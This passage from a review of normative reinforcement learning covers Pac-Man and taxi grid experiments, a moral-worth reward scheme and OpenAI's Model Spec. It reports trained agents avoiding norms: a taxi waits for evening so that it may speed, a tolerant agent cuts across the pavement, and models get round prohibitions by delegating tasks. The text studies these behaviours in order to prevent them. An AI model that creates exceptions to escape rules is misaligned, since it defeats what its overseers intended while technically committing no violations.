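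The third test was about what to do when a breach is unavoidable. Pac-Man stands between two power pellets with a ghost beyond each, and can't win. Under an added rule, if Pac-Man is not benevolent, it should eat the orange ghost and not the blue one. When it could choose any action, the table-based agent stayed still in every test game and lost without eating a ghost. When Schiehl allowed only moves east or west, it always went east and ate the orange ghost. An agent with the compensatory signal would have eaten the orange ghost in both versions, for the points. This supports the sub-ideal reading of the signal, though only for one choice in a tiny maze.

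### A taxi with two advisers

Alcaraz replaces the theorem prover with a system of competing arguments. The pipeline, called π-NoCCHIO, models each interested party, such as a taxi company or the police, as an "avatar", a list of arguments and the arguments they attack. After each action, the program builds a graph for every norm from the arguments that apply in the new state. For the ban on stopping, "this is a taxi" attacks the norm, and "there is a parking space nearby" attacks "this is a taxi". The program then works out which arguments survive. If the norm survives and the agent has not complied, the signal is -1. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else decides between them, the program uses a fixed ranking of the parties.

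The agent ranks avoiding violations above the task and applies the lexicographic filter either strictly or with a tolerance. Designers can remove the avatars after training, which keeps each party's reasons private, and reconnect them to investigate an accident. A separate algorithm, ARIA, learns exceptions from records of past behaviour, so designers don't have to write them all by hand, but they still have to know the norm itself.

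Alcaraz tested the agents on a 10-by-10 grid in which a taxi earns 100 points for collecting a passenger and taking them to a building. The taxi loses 1 point per step, or half a point at high speed. Three norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. A taxi in service may stop on the road if there is no parking space nearby, and a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counts as late and may speed, except in the city. One passenger waits on the road and another at a parking spot, where the taxi loses 5 points for a pickup.

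There were four versions of the environment, and each agent trained for two million steps.

| Version | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | Basic task; best score without violations 79 | 77, no violations |
| Taxi-B | Free waiting before pickup and a bonus for it; best score 140.5 | 140.5, no violations |
| Taxi-C | The speeding ban sometimes applies despite an exception | Agents complied; no separate score |
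| Taxi-D | A shortcut across one pavement tile | Strict agent avoided it; tolerant agent took it |

The agent falls 2 points short in Taxi-A because its state records time only in blocks of five steps. It can't tell exactly when the morning ends and its working day begins, so it wastes a step. In Taxi-D, the tolerance of 1 allowed one violation, and the agent committed one. Alcaraz did not run a weighted sum or a reward-only agent on these grids, so the results show that the pipeline can work, but not that it does better than a simpler method.

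### Exceptions that the agent creates

In Taxi-B, the agent learned to wait until evening before collecting its passenger, because late taxis may speed. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to adopting a dog during the COVID-19 lockdowns to be allowed outside. A signal that correctly reports every exception makes this possible, and giving top priority to avoiding violations doesn't prevent it, because the agent commits none.

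Alcaraz separates a violation, which breaks a norm that is in force, from non-compliance, which also includes acting against a norm that an exception has suspended. An agent is responsible for an exception if it took an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have. The simplest remedy, Lex, ranks three objectives: avoiding violations, then avoiding non-compliance with norms whose exceptions the agent is responsible for, then maximizing reward.

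The two other remedies add goals. Lex-C puts two more levels before reward, one for reaching as many goals as possible and one for complying even with norms that somebody else defeated. Lex-O uses the same levels but excuses an agent that created the exception while pursuing another legitimate goal. Alcaraz tried all three, and an agent that maximizes reward alone, on six small problems:

| Problem | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
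|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road blocked and no way round, so driving on the pavement is permitted | right | right | right | right |
| The same, with a longer legal route | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Energy system takes too little from a shared pool so that it may buy from the grid | wrong | right | right | right |
| The same, but it shares the saved energy with neighbours | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
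| Tram waits until it is late so that it may speed | wrong | right | right | right |
| The same at a busy stop, where waiting serves more people | wrong | right | right | right |
| Total right | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Where a method was indifferent between two paths, Alcaraz scored the worse one, which makes the test stricter. But the definition of norm avoidance, the problems and the right answers all come from the same thesis, and one of the answers is open to dispute. In the problem with the neighbours, Lex-C shares the energy but then doesn't buy more. Alcaraz thinks the system should do both, and concedes that anyone who disagrees should prefer Lex-C, which would then get all six problems right.

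The test for responsibility compares two learned values exactly, so, as with any strict comparison, a tiny difference can decide the result. The six problems involve no chance, but in a busy street nearly every action slightly changes the probability of some exception, and the agent would be responsible for almost all of them. Alcaraz suggests tolerances for uncertain environments, but an agent could then create an exception through a series of actions that each stay within the tolerance.

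These agents still follow a fixed order. They cope with exceptions because Alcaraz added levels to it and changed what the levels measure.

### Moral values without hard limits

In *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024) start from values instead of rules. Their example is driving near a school just after classes end. Slowing down is prudent, but they treat it as a guideline to follow where possible, not a strict constraint. A designer marks each value as positive, negative or neutral for the agent, and each step in the environment promotes a value, demotes it or does not affect it. The reward then has four counts: good caused, good undone, harm caused and harm repaired.

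No value ranks above another of the same kind, but the agent minimizes the harm count first and then, among the policies that do so, maximizes the good count. Repairing a harm reduces the harm count by slightly less than one. If it subtracted exactly one, a policy that causes harm and repairs it would have the same harm count as one that causes none, as in the compensatory reading.

| Policy | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Good caused | Net harm if a repair earns half credit |
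|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Green | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Red | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Blue ranks first and red last, although red does the most good. The framework is therefore flexible about single values but strict about harm in general, since no amount of good can justify one extra unit of harm. All negative values count equally, so one act of greed weighs as much as one act of cruelty. Stojanovski and colleagues leave rankings among values to future work and report no experiments.

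### Published guidelines for AI models

Companies that train language models publish documents on how the models should behave, and these rank some rules and leave others to judgment. The overview of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains red-line principles, under which human safety and human rights are "paramount", and the document includes a chain of command for reconciling instructions. In October 2026 the company reorganized the Spec around five values for its models: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both.

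Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the red lines and the basic chain of command unchanged. The rules differ in who can set them aside:

| Rules | Who can set them aside |
|---|---|
| Red lines and root-level rules, which only the Spec itself can supply | Neither developers nor users |
| User-level principles, such as controlling side effects | The user, by saying so |
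| Guidelines | Anyone, even implicitly through the context |

The five values are not fixed limits like those in the first row. OpenAI describes faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, but Mowshowitz notes that the values often conflict and that the Spec is necessarily about tradeoffs. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The result is a partial ranking, in which the levels are strictly ordered but considerations within a level are weighed against each other.

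The chain of command ranks instructions by who gave them, not by how much harm a breach would do. The October update moved the control of side effects from the root level to the user level, so a user can now waive it, however large the side effect, unless a higher rule also covers the case. Under another root-level rule, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless it has explicit instructions not to. Another addition bars models from getting around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly, which is one form of norm avoidance.

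Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as emphasizing character and virtue. A rule of action defines particular acts as violations, so a designer could at least try to turn it into a violation signal. A virtue such as patience rarely defines violations this way, because the same delay can be patient in one conversation and unhelpful in another.

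### Tests in which the ranking changes

None of these experiments tests whether an agent can follow a ranking that changes with the situation. Taxi-C comes closest, because its ban on speeding applied with a probability of 10% even when the taxi had an exception, and a label in the agent's state marked when this happened. But this only switches one norm on and off, and never reverses the order of two norms. Schiehl's trapped Pac-Man faced a rule that applies only after a breach, but the ranking of its two violations never changed.

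A better test would use a small world with two rules that often conflict, such as protecting a patient's privacy and informing relatives, and a visible feature of the situation that decides which rule comes first. The agents would train in some situations and face new combinations in the test. One agent would have a fixed order with plain signals, another a fixed order with signals from a theorem prover, and a third an order that depends on the state, as in Wray and colleagues' car. Comparing these with a fourth agent, which uses weights that depend on the state, would show whether strict priority adds anything. The researchers would count breaches of each rule separately, because a total doesn't show which rule an agent broke.

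In half of the tests, the agent should be able to influence the situation, for example by waiting until the ranking changes in its favour. An agent that follows the right ranking at every moment could still steer itself into situations where the ranking suits it, as the taxi did when it waited for evening.

The last part of the test would change the rules after training. Schiehl's agents have to start learning again whenever the rule book changes. Alcaraz's taxi can respond when an operator switches a norm it was trained on on or off, but not when the operator adds a new one.
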